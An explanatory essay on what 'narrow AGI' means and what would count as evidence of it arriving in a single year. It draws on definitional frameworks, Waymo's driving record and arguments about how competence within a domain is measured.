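# Could "narrow AGI" arrive within a single year, and what would count as evidence for it?

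## What people mean by "narrow AGI"

"Narrow AGI" is a loose phrase for an AI system that can do nearly all the work of one field, such as law or software engineering, about as well as a competent professional, but can't do everything that people do. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which most writers take to mean AI that matches humans across essentially all cognitive tasks. "Narrow AGI" has no founding text or agreed definition. It combines two terms that used to be opposites, and people have applied it, or close variants of it, to systems as different as the chess computers of 1997 and a legal research system that its advocate is still waiting for. Whether narrow AGI could arrive within a single year, say 2027, depends a good deal on which meaning is intended.

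### Narrow AI and AGI

A narrow AI is a system for one task or a fixed family of tasks. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 and could only play chess. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) describes a narrow system as one that a person usually has to reprogram or reconfigure when the setting or the desired behaviour changes even slightly. Until a few years ago, every AI system in practical use was narrow.

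The term AGI dates from 1997, the year of Deep Blue's victory. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for machines that could take over almost any operation that otherwise needs a human mind. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, independently coined the term in 2001, and Ben Goertzel used it as the title of a book.

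It caught on partly as a complaint. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that researchers took it up because they thought projects like Deep Blue had pulled the field away from its original goal of broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers the word less kindly, as a pejorative that sorted colleagues into those doing serious work and those wasting their time on games. Either way, the people who promoted "AGI" defined it against the very adjective that now stands in front of it. (Whether the combination contradicts itself is a question of its own.)

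The definition of AGI remains vague. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, calls it "even less well defined than AI". In its charter, OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work better than people. More than thirty researchers, including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, instead defined it as an AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. In *Is AGI the right goal for AI?*, Marcus objects that economic definitions mix facts about capital and wages with facts about cognition.

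Two separate measurements underlie the disagreement: how many kinds of task a system can do, and how well it does them. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, contrasts pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were general but could barely string an argument together. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that developers train to predict the next word in a passage of text. That task is narrow in a sense, but doing it well requires knowing grammar and a great deal about the world, so there is no obvious limit to the range of things one can ask of the finished model.

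### Three uses that conflict

In an online discussion of why definitions of AGI have drifted, one commenter said that chess engines achieved narrow AGI, or even narrow superintelligence, in 1997. On this reading, the phrase covers any machine that reaches human level at any task, however small, including a pocket calculator. A forecast that narrow AGI will exist by the end of 2027 would then be true but worthless, because such machines already exist.

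A reader who commented under Marcus's essay used a similar phrase for something much harder to achieve. Marcus had argued that the industry should build specialised tools for particular problems instead of one-size-fits-all models. The reader replied that nobody will see true AGI before "domain-specific AGI" for legal research and analysis. The reader argued that law offers AI the best possible conditions, because practically every case is in one data set and commercial services such as Westlaw have already labelled the connections between cases. If AI cannot master law, the reader concluded, general intelligence is a pipe dream. This is one person's comment and proves nothing about law, but it uses the term for a system that does not exist yet and that must come before AGI.

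The third use is about coding. An agent is software that uses AI to take actions towards a goal, while a plain chatbot only offers suggestions. Gradient Institute's *AI in software engineering* describes how AI help with code has changed from a couple of years earlier, when it mostly meant autocomplete. A coding agent now reads a written request, works across many files, runs the program, reads the error messages, writes tests, fixes what failed and repeats the process until the software works.

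Developers get this persistence partly through reinforcement learning, a training method in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually shifts towards the actions that earn more. In coding, another program can assign the reward by running tests that either pass or fail. In mathematics, a program can compare the system's answer with a known one. No human has to grade each attempt, so the system can practise an enormous number of times.

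In January 2026 the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, an investor in OpenAI, announced that AGI had arrived and that coding agents were its first example. Its essay *2026* defines AGI as "the ability to figure things out" and lists products that "function as" a legal associate, a recruiter or a mathematician. The essay is evidence of how people use the term but of little else, since its writers say they are investors with no standing to propose a technical definition. By September 2026 executives at OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia had also declared that AGI was here, and AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found no definition or test in either statement.

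Most replies to such claims address general AGI rather than the narrow version. In *Greenland and the limits of Artificial General Intelligence*, Liu showed ChatGPT a page about the crisis then under way over Greenland and reports that its responses flatly described the crisis as made up. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd answered people who had called coding agents AGI by listing things that models of early 2026 still did worse than almost any human, such as piloting a drone or finding and managing a contractor to decorate a bathroom. These are fair points against AGI, but they count for very little against the claim that an AI can do the whole job of a software engineer, because that job doesn't involve tasks like managing a decorator.

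Researchers have also begun to use the term "AGI" for single fields. *SWE-AGI* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a software engineering benchmark, a fixed set of scored tasks for comparing systems. It tests whether language models can build production-scale software on their own from an explicit specification. That is a large and valuable part of software engineering, but engineers also have to work out what the specification should be.

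### The "Levels of AGI" grid

The best-known attempt to map all this comes from Google DeepMind. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, proposed the "Levels of AGI" framework, which they have since revised. It is a grid whose rows measure performance and whose columns measure generality. From level 2 upwards, it compares systems with adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English prose is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. The examples reflect the state of AI in September 2023.

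| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | none | calculator software | crowdsourced human work |
| 1. Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT and its rivals |
| 2. Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none yet |
| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | none yet |
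| 4. Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none yet |
| 5. Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, the chess engine Stockfish | none yet (this would be superintelligence) |

The grid rules out the 1997 usage because Deep Blue ranks high only in the narrow column, and better performance doesn't make a system more general.

A system that could do all of a software engineer's work is much harder to place. The narrow column is for a "clearly scoped task or set of tasks". The general column is for a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones, which involve a system's grasp of its own abilities, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. Software engineering is not clearly scoped, because new tools and strange bugs turn up all the time. A good engineer has to learn the tools and notice when a request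 makes no sense, so the system would need some of the metacognitive abilities in the general column. But it might be hopeless at drafting a will or planning a school timetable, in which case it would lack the wide range that the general column requires and would fall between the two.

Some placements in the framework show how soft the boundary between narrow and general AI is. Morris and colleagues say that a car able to drive itself anywhere would probably be a narrow AI at level 4 or 5, even though nearly any situation can arise on a road. *Preparing for legal super intelligence*, from Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, cites self-driving cars as a specialised superintelligence. The framework also allows a general system to reach higher levels on a subset of tasks. A broad language model with expert ability in software could therefore be classed as "Emerging AGI", while a dedicated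 system doing the same work would be classed as "Expert Narrow AI", even though there might be no difference between them for an employer.

The framework's designers ask which tasks should count towards generality and what proportion of them a system must master, but they leave both questions to future research. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) treats the framework as a structured space for locating systems, with no single threshold. That suits a survey of the field, but a forecast needs a line that a system either crosses or does not.

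In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) argue that generality comes in degrees and set out a scale from 0 to 5. Level 1 is mastery of one specific task, as with AlphaGo, which plays only the board game Go. Level 2 is mastery of closely related tasks with a common structure, such as board games in general. A level 3 agent works across domains that call on different abilities, such as linguistic, logical and creative ones, and ChatGPT-3.5 already qualified. An agent that mastered a whole profession would probably fall between levels 2 and 3, because a profession's tasks are grouped together as one person's paid work and don't have much structure in common.

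*Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (Zhang, Qi and Zhou, 2024) adds a "Broad" column to the DeepMind grid and puts a "specialized generalist" in it. At its first stage, this system performs at the 90th percentile of skilled adults in one domain and at least as well as an unskilled human in nearly all others. This is the closest concept to narrow AGI in the research literature, but it is stricter in two ways. It requires expert performance in the domain, where narrow AGI might require only that of a competent professional, and it sets a minimum level of ability outside the domain.

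### A working definition

For forecasting, narrow AGI is a system that does nearly all the tasks of one domain, including unfamiliar ones, at the level of a competent professional and without an expert doing the parts it can't.

The first part is a bounded domain, meaning a field of work with recognisable limits. Legal research is a smaller domain than law, which is smaller than office work. A chess engine would count as narrow AGI if the domain were small enough, and a large enough domain would erase the difference between narrow AGI and AGI. A forecaster therefore has to name the domain before the year begins, or they will be tempted to shrink it afterwards until some existing product fits.

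A narrow AGI is "general" in the sense that it is broad within its domain. It has to handle nearly everything that comes up in the field, including kinds of problems its developers did not prepare it for. Chess does not count as a domain here because it is a single task with fixed rules. A system that excels at one part of a profession but does poorly at the rest does not qualify either.

The third part is human level, meaning the level of a competent professional rather than a genius or a random person. It is not immediately obvious what meeting that standard across a whole domain requires.

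Finally, the agent must not rely on an expert to make up for gaps in its competence. Clients may still say what they want, as they would to a human professional. But if an engineer has to review the agent's work to catch its mistakes, the engineer is supplying part of the competence. Sequoia Capital concedes in its essay that agents sometimes confidently take the wrong approach. An agent can still meet the definition if it notices this and changes course, but not if it needs a specialist to notice, however much time it saves.

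A general model that is good enough in one field meets the definition, and so does a purpose-built one. The definition doesn't depend on how the system works internally or what it can do in other fields.

### Exists, on sale, has replaced people

"Narrow AGI will arrive in 2027" can still mean three things: that a suitable system exists in some laboratory, that customers can buy it, or that it has replaced people in their jobs. Morris and colleagues separate ability from use. They argue that if a definition of AGI requires AI to have displaced workers, legal and social obstacles can delay the date even when the technology is ready. An ability can also go unnoticed when a product is hard to use. They rated DALL-E 2 as expert in principle but perhaps only competent in practice, because most users could not write the prompts that produced its best pictures.

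Normal Tech's *AGI is not a milestone* argues that even AGI would have no immediate effect on the world, because capable AI changes an economy only after many complementary innovations, which spread only as fast as people and institutions adapt. This is persuasive as a warning against predicting job losses from a laboratory result. It is less persuasive when the developer is also the customer, since a company whose AI could do AI research could use it without selling it to anyone or waiting for other industries to adapt.

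The three claims also do not build neatly on one another. A firm can sell an agent that "functions as" a legal associate without the agent meeting the definition. If AI does half of everyone's work, an employer can cut staff and have fewer people do the other half, even though no system can do the whole job. Sales and layoffs are easier for outsiders to see than an unreleased system, but neither proves that narrow AGI exists.

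The working definition concerns only what a system can do, so "arrives in 2027" means by default that a system with the ability exists before the end of that year, whether or not anyone can buy it. Suppose a laboratory finishes a qualifying system in November 2027 and starts selling it the next spring, but most customers take years to reorganise around it. A forecaster who had predicted that the system would exist in 2027 would be right, while one who had predicted sales or replacement that year would be wrong.

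## Whether competence can be general inside one domain

The working definition asks for a system that is general within one domain, and there is a simple argument that nothing could fit that description. It starts from the thought that every domain is either closed, so that somebody could list its kinds of task in advance, or open, so that new kinds keep turning up. It then goes like this:

1. A system that masters a closed domain is a narrow AI, however difficult the tasks are. Chess engines are the obvious case.
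2. Tasks in an open domain can draw on anything people know. A lawyer might spend March on a collapsed bridge and April on a missed tumour.
3. A system that can use anything people know, as well as people use it, is a full AGI.
4. Whatever masters a domain is therefore either a narrow AI or an AGI, and "narrow AGI" is a name for nothing.

If the argument works, forecasters should drop the phrase "narrow AGI" and ask only when AGI will arrive. The conclusion follows from the premises, so the argument fails only if one of them is false.

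### Closed, open and in between

*Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) supports the idea that mastery of a closed domain is always narrow, and proposes "closed-scope AI" as a clearer name for narrow AI. It classes the language models of 2023 as closed-scope because they could handle only the sorts of task that people had already put on the Internet, though it acknowledges that this range is wider than any single human mind covers. It classes humans as open-ended because much of what fills the Internet today is work that nobody knew how to do a century ago. By this standard, a machine could do every kind of legal task that anyone has ever written about and still be a narrow AI.

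This makes the premise safe but not very informative, since "narrow" no longer implies that the job is small. The verdict on language models is also out of date. NDTV (2026) reported that in November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic completed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, the company's general-purpose model, and nobody had put a method for such a proof on the Internet.

The step from "open" to "anything people know" is weaker, because an endless supply of tasks can still leave some out, just as the infinitely many even numbers leave out 7. Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, makes the same point with the term "limited domain generality". Yampolskiy counts an agent as fully general if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn. An agent with limited domain generality can do this only in some domains, though there may be infinitely many of them. On this account,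 dolphins, mice and people are each general over different but overlapping sets of domains.

A defender of the dilemma can reply that although legal tasks are only some of the tasks in the world, any piece of knowledge might matter to one of them, as the bridge and the tumour do. That's true, so a good legal system needs to know a little about many subjects. But the lawyer with the bridge case only has to follow an engineer's report, spot where it is vague and ask the engineer about it, not design a bridge. The third premise treats using a bit of knowledge from every field as the same as doing the work of every field, which is a much larger achievement.

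So there seems to be room between the two horns. How much room depends on what "general" means.

### Doing many things and learning new ones

General competence can refer to how many kinds of task a system can already do or to how efficiently it learns new ones. The AI researcher François Chollet argued for the second meaning in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), and ARC Prize, which runs a competition built on his ideas, defines AGI as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans.

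Chollet's formal definition treats intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks. It takes account of priors (what a system knows before it starts), experience (the data or practice it gets) and generalisation difficulty (roughly, how far the new tasks differ from what it has practised). If two students get the same mark in Spanish, one after a month and one after ten years, we can infer little from the mark alone about who is better at learning languages. The same is true of machines, because a developer with enough training data can reach almost any level of skill at a task. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of results on Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles, found that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand.

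Chollet also distinguishes several degrees of generalisation, which Yampolskiy quotes. In local generalisation, a system handles new examples of a task it already knows, such as recognising digits in a stranger's handwriting. In broad generalisation, it handles situations nobody anticipated across "a broad category of related tasks". Extreme generalisation covers the whole range of tasks within human experience, though Chollet says that even this is general only in a limited sense. One could add universality, which would include tasks unrelated to people.

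Broad generalisation describes well what "general" has to mean in "narrow AGI". The system must handle surprises, but only those of a related kind, which is well short of AGI. The dilemma depends on omitting this level of generalisation.

A forecaster still has to decide how much learning efficiency to require. A system that cannot learn might do nearly everything in a field when its developers finish it, then become less competent as tax law changes or programmers adopt new tools. If a field produces a new kind of task every month and the system needs a year of retraining for each one, it will fall behind, however broad it was at the start. In a field that hardly changes, slow learning would matter much less. So the working definition requires only that a system learn as fast as its field changes, which is a weaker requirement than Chollet's and might be much easier to meet.

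The choice of measure alone can determine whether a system counts as general. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current generative systems were already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It checked the claim against several families of definition, and the claim held only under those based on performance, not those based on learning efficiency or psychological tests. Narrow AGI will lead to the same dispute on a smaller scale unless forecasters state which measure they are using.

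Another view is that the middle step can be defined but does not occur in practice. *Generative AI vs. AGI* describes a "core AGI hypothesis", that building systems with broad scope and strong generalisation is a different kind of undertaking from building narrower ones. If so, developers might not reach broad generalisation in one field by gradually widening a narrow system. The paper notes that researchers are far from agreeing on whether the boundary between the two kinds of system is continuous.

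### Whether human professionals are general

Human beings seem to be a counterexample to the dilemma. A competent lawyer has mastered an open domain but can't do most other jobs. The dilemma implies that the lawyer must be either a narrow system or a master of everything, and neither seems right.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, would mostly accept the first option. They argue that people are specialists whom evolution equipped for a small set of tasks that mattered to survival, and that we feel general because we can't see our own blind spots. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever. He is astonishing compared with other people, but he and everyone else are bad at chess compared with a program that is not particularly hard to write.

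Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, a human brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that under real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. This seems right about people. But by the same reasoning no real system is general, including any that developers might build, so it can't be a special reason to reject narrow AGI. If the word "general" is useful at all, it must mean general relative to some range of tasks.

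The paper also claims that specialised systems will beat general ones, partly because of the "No Free Lunch" theorem. Roughly, the theorem implies that no learning method beats all others when averaged over every possible problem. This supports the claim less than it appears to, because the average includes a vast number of problems with no pattern, and real work isn't a random sample of all possible problems. AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is better evidence for specialisation, since its designers aimed everything at one scientific task. But Claude is a general model and does mathematics at the highest level, so both the specialised and the general route seem open.

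A harder objection to the lawyer example is that lawyers are generally intelligent people who went to law school. Their competence is bounded, but they may need general intelligence to acquire it and to apply it to unusual cases. If so, a machine would need general intelligence too, and the dilemma would return.

*Emergence is Overrated* (Kilov, 2026) gathers psychological evidence that skill transfers badly even between neighbouring fields. Neurologists do poorly when they diagnose heart cases. Radiologists, who search images for a living, were no better than other people at finding the hidden figure in *Where's Waldo?* pictures. Another study found no link between surgeons' years of practice and their scores on a keyhole surgery simulator; only earlier practice on that simulator predicted who did well.

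Experts often struggle with new cases in their own field. Chess masters remember positions from real games far better than beginners do, but lose most of that advantage when the pieces are placed at random. When researchers made arbitrary changes to the rules of bridge, better players found it harder to adapt than weaker ones. Expert accountants had more trouble than novices applying a new tax law that replaced an old one. Kilov concludes that expertise is mostly a huge stock of particular patterns, and that experts look flexible because they have met so many variations before. An AGI could then be an "archipelago of experts", a large collection of thinly connected specialised modules.

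This is good evidence that professionals rely less on a general faculty in their daily work than one might think. It is weaker evidence about learning. The accountants struggled with the new law, but the profession does learn new tax laws, so accountants must have some ability to learn them. A machine might get its patterns in another way, from more training than any human could sit through, but it would still need some way to handle cases those patterns don't cover.

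The working definition requires competence on unfamiliar tasks, which is a lower bar than brilliance. If Kilov is right, even human professionals don't handle every unfamiliar task brilliantly. The fair comparison is with how a competent accountant performs in the first weeks of a new law, mistakes included.

Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, distinguishes narrow from general AI by how much adjusting humans have to do. Much of the work in building an AI system is choosing hyperparameters, which are settings the system doesn't learn from data, such as how large a correction it makes after each error. Kriuk proposes a stage between narrow and general AI at which a system needs no such settings and still does well across a diverse range of tasks. Kriuk says no system has reached this stage yet.

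Kriuk thinks a bridge from narrow to general AI needs three properties. The first is coverage, the range of tasks a system handles, and Kriuk rates large language models very highly on it. The second is autonomy of adaptation, the ability to adjust to a new task without a person redesigning or retuning anything. Kriuk sees only partial progress here, because the human's work has only shifted to writing a suitable prompt or choosing the material for further training. The third is structural adaptation, a system's ability to change its own internal design to suit the problem. Kriuk sees almost no progress on this from larger models.

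That last requirement seems too strict for judging competence at work. A human accountant who needs a spreadsheet opens one instead of rebuilding their brain to work like one, and an AI agent can do the same. Counting settings is also an odd way to measure a finished worker, since the count mostly reflects how much effort went into training. But the requirement does raise the useful question of who does the adapting when the work changes. If engineers have to step in each time, the competence belongs partly to them, and the system has mastered only the domain they prepared it for.

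### Which mental abilities one domain needs

The third premise of the dilemma has a version that one can check in some detail. If mastering any open domain took the full set of human mental abilities, then narrow AGI would collapse into AGI after all. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, supply a list of those abilities. Theirs is the "well-educated adult" definition of AGI, and they test for it with ten abilities taken from a leading psychological theory of human cognition:

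- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- on-the-spot reasoning, which means solving new problems without relying only on learned routines
- working memory, for holding and changing information in mind
- long-term memory storage, for keeping newly learned information
- long-term memory retrieval, which includes not making things up
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed at simple mental tasks

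Each ability counts for 10% of a total score, and 100% means AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both models are old now, but GPT-5's result still shows that an AI system can be strong in some of these abilities and lack another entirely. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage.

No single domain needs all ten abilities equally. Legal research needs knowledge, reading, reasoning and retrieval accurate enough to avoid citing invented precedents, but almost no hearing, very little geometry and no quick reactions. Driving depends on vision, reaction time and a sense of where things are, with some hearing for sirens, and doesn't require writing essays or doing calculus. A system with perfect scores on seven abilities and zero on the other three would reach only 70%, far short of AGI by this test,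 but it might have everything that one of these fields requires.

On-the-spot reasoning, which in this list includes planning and working out what other people have in mind, is the exception. Every open domain needs it, more or less by definition, because an open domain is one where learned routines aren't enough. Part of the dilemma therefore remains, since a narrow AGI can't be a set of routines and needs some of what makes an AGI general. It is less clear whether every open domain needs long-term memory. A taxi driver can forget each passenger after the trip, while a lawyer has to remember a case for months, although a well-kept file might replace much of that memory.

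A high total wouldn't prove competence in a field either, because Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out motor skills and specialised economic know-how. A well-educated adult with all ten abilities would still have to learn law before practising it.

### Driving inside drawn limits

Driving is the hardest real example, because engineers have written down where the domain stops. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), following an industry standard, defines an "operational design domain" as the operating conditions a driving system is specifically designed for. The limits can concern weather, geography, time of day or type of road.

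The same standard contains the well-known levels of automation. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, explains in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that a Level 2 system needs an alert driver ready to take over at any moment, and a Level 3 system needs one who can step in on request. A Level 4 system does all the driving with no human supervision, but only under certain conditions. A Level 5 system would do it under all conditions, and none exists. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines the levels by the role a system's design gives to the human and the machine, not by how well the system drives, so a Level 4 car could still drive terribly.

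A Level 4 car is restricted to an operational design domain, which limits the conditions it drives in but doesn't list the events it may meet. "Surface streets in San Francisco" has a clear edge on a map, but inside that edge a driver may meet a burst water main, a film crew or a police officer waving traffic onto the wrong side of the road. Level 4 can therefore be open within a firm boundary, so the open side of the dilemma isn't limited to Level 5. This is enough to show that narrow AGI isn't a contradiction, though it doesn't show whether any car has achieved it.

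The best candidate is Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had recorded 271.3 million miles with no human driver in five areas of the United States. Its cars were in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, against an estimated 3.77 for human drivers on comparable streets, a reduction of 82%. The reduction was 95% for crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

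These are the company's own calculations, but the independent study by IIHS also found that Waymo crashed less often than human drivers. It covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower overall and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, its rate was slightly higher than that of human drivers.

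The record is strong evidence about city streets, but neither comparison covers freeways. Waymo's human benchmark excludes them, and its cars didn't use them without a driver during the IIHS study, although freeways account for 22% of the crashes that human drivers report to police, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The newspaper adds that robotaxis often travel empty, which lowers the injury count regardless of how well they drive.

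Waymo has had its worst trouble on freeways. When it opened them to passengers in November 2025, its co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master" (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). The company stopped the service in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction sites, recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June and resumed freeway rides in July (Engadget, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, 2026). The recall report described more than a dozen entries into closed work zones (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, 2026).

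The repairs didn't prevent further failures. On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 near San Francisco. The next day, another moved to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo suspended freeway rides everywhere (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo says the construction incidents caused no injuries or collisions.

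That last fact is reassuring about safety, but it also shows that the statistics miss some failures. A car that drives through a row of cones, or stops in a power cut and blocks the street, still adds to the safe record if it hits nobody. Phil Koopman, a specialist in vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, makes a similar complaint in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026): combined safety figures can understate unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents. Crash rates measure how much harm a driver does, so a driver can have an excellent crash rate and still fail at many of the unusual tasks that make the domain open.

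Roadworks aren't very unusual, since most human drivers see them every week. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) predicts this sort of pattern, in which a system combines superhuman ability with surprising errors inside a single domain. Such systems, including Waymo's cars, are hard to place on any scale from worse than a human to better than a human, because they belong at both ends.

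### What Musk and LeCun disagreed about

Later that month Waymo's problem became part of an argument about superintelligence. After news of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Musk, whose company Tesla also makes self-driving cars, said that superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and a co-author of the paper by Goldfeder and colleagues, replied on November 22 that this was a strange kind of superintelligence. In a post that NDTV reproduced, he wrote that there was still no Level 5 driving, even though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours of practice and Musk has billions of hours of training data.

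LeCun's reply makes one point about scope and another about learning. The point about scope holds machines to an unfair standard. Level 5 means driving under all conditions, and a teenager with 20 hours of practice can't do that safely either, for example on an icy mountain road at night. Another user made the related objection that Level 5 is irrelevant when superhuman cars are already taking paying passengers.

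The point about learning is much better. Somebody replied that the 17-year-old had really had 17 years of training, meaning that LeCun had left out the priors and most of the experience. But 17 years at 16 waking hours a day is only about 100,000 hours, and a billion hours of driving data is ten thousand times as much. Evolution gave the teenager a head start too, and nobody knows how to convert that into hours, but people still seem to need far less practice than cars do.

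None of this counts against a narrow AGI for mathematics, which wouldn't need to drive. But it explains why the roadworks were such a problem for driving, because a system that learns slowly depends on its engineers whenever it meets something it hasn't practised.

### Whether Waymo's driver is a narrow AGI

On city streets, Waymo's system comes close to the working definition. It works without a human driver in a bounded but open-ended domain, and by the most important measure it is a good deal better than a competent human. But it is unreliable in unfamiliar cases. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* lists several that did not involve freeways. Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars in December 2025 because some had passed school buses that had their red lights flashing, and it paused service in Georgia and Texas in May 2026 because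 cars were entering flooded streets. Telling a human driver once is usually enough to correct such a mistake. Waymo had to recall a fleet or stop the service, and on freeways its cars entered work zones again after the corrections. By Kriuk's test, then, people are still doing a large part of the adapting.

The system could reasonably be called a very broad narrow AI that is most of the way to narrow AGI on surface streets. But it isn't a narrow AGI for driving as passengers understand the job, which includes taking the freeway to the airport.

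Someone could still defend the stronger label by redefining the domain as "driving on surface streets, without floods or power cuts". An operational design domain is prone to being narrowed like this because the company that builds the car has a large say in its limits and good safety reasons to tighten them after a failure. Waymo did this in November, when it removed freeways from its domain in every city at once. The change made the domain suit the car better without improving the car's driving.

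## What "human level" requires across a whole domain

A company can redefine a domain until its product fits, and "human level" is just as easy to redefine. In the working definition, it means the level of a competent professional. Two forecasters could accept that wording, watch the same system do the same work and still disagree about whether it qualifies, because they compare it with different people, count different tasks or tolerate different amounts of failure, expense and supervision.

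### Which human, and with what tools

Many definitions of AGI require a machine to do almost everything a human can. Duraisamy, in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*, relays an objection from Eddy Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who argued in *Nature* that human-level AI had already arrived. They ask which human the definition means. If it means a composite of the best person at every task, no human qualifies. They add that nobody expects an ordinary physicist to match Einstein.

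Even within a single profession, people can end up comparing an AI with a composite of different experts. They compare it with a top radiologist when it reads a scan and with an excellent paediatrician when it talks to a frightened child, though few doctors are both. A fair comparison uses the same kind of person for the whole job. The working definition uses roughly the median practitioner, because clients regularly hire people of that standard and consider them competent.

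What the person is allowed to look up also matters. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in the journal Science of MAI-DxO, an AI system for diagnosis. On very hard simulated cases, the system was right about 83% of the time. General physicians were right 36% of the time with reference materials and 22% without them, according to *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026). The title's "4 times" holds only against the doctors without references. Doctors at work can look things up, and the system was a little over twice as accurate as the doctors who had references.

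### Which tasks, and how much each one counts

Whether an AI can do "nearly all the tasks" depends on how the tasks are counted. Suppose a family doctor's work consists of ten kinds of task and an AI does nine of them well. The AI covers 90% of the job if each kind counts equally. But if the tenth kind is examining patients by hand, and this takes 40% of the doctor's hours, the AI covers only 60% of the hours. Weighting the tasks by how much harm a mistake would do might give another answer.

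The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that no weighting is uniquely right. One formula might put a system's general intelligence at 3.56, while another, about as plausible, gives a very different number. The problem is smaller within a profession, because fees, working hours and negligence law already show roughly which tasks matter. It also shrinks as a system improves, because an AI that does everything important as well as a professional will score high under every sensible weighting. So if a claim to human level depends on one particular weighting, the system probably does something important much worse than a professional.

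A loosely worded definition can hide such gaps. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, defines AGI as an AI "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that people can do on a computer. Taken literally, this definition would include a system that matched 51% of experts at 51% of those tasks. Mollick acknowledges that it leaves out most jobs, because using a computer is usually only one part of them.

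### Twenty steps in a row

Even with the tasks and weights settled, a system can score high on separate tasks and still have a low success rate on whole jobs. Suppose a job has 20 steps and one uncorrected mistake ruins the result. If the system has a chance *p* of getting each step right, and mistakes are independent, its chance of getting the whole job right is *p*²⁰. A system that is right 95% of the time on each step finishes the job correctly only 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time.

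| Chance that each step is right | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

To get the whole 20-step job right 95% of the time, the system could make only about one mistake in every 390 steps. A system that scores 95% on single steps therefore still makes about 20 times too many mistakes, even though its score may look close to the maximum. Sceptics may also underestimate small gains. Raising single-step accuracy from 95% to 99% more than doubles the success rate on 20-step jobs, so a system could go from usually failing to usually succeeding within a year without a dramatic jump in its scores.

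The calculation assumes that mistakes are spread evenly, but they often aren't. A system that gets every step right in 95 jobs out of 100 and every step wrong in the other five scores 95% on both steps and jobs. For real systems, some jobs are probably easy and others hopeless, which would make the 36% figure too low.

Checking each step weakens the argument further. Suppose a checker catches four out of five wrong steps and never rejects a right one, and the system redoes a rejected step until it passes. Out of 100 first attempts, 95 are right, one is wrong but passes, and the system redoes the other four. Each step is then right about 99% of the time, and the whole job succeeds 81% of the time instead of 36%.

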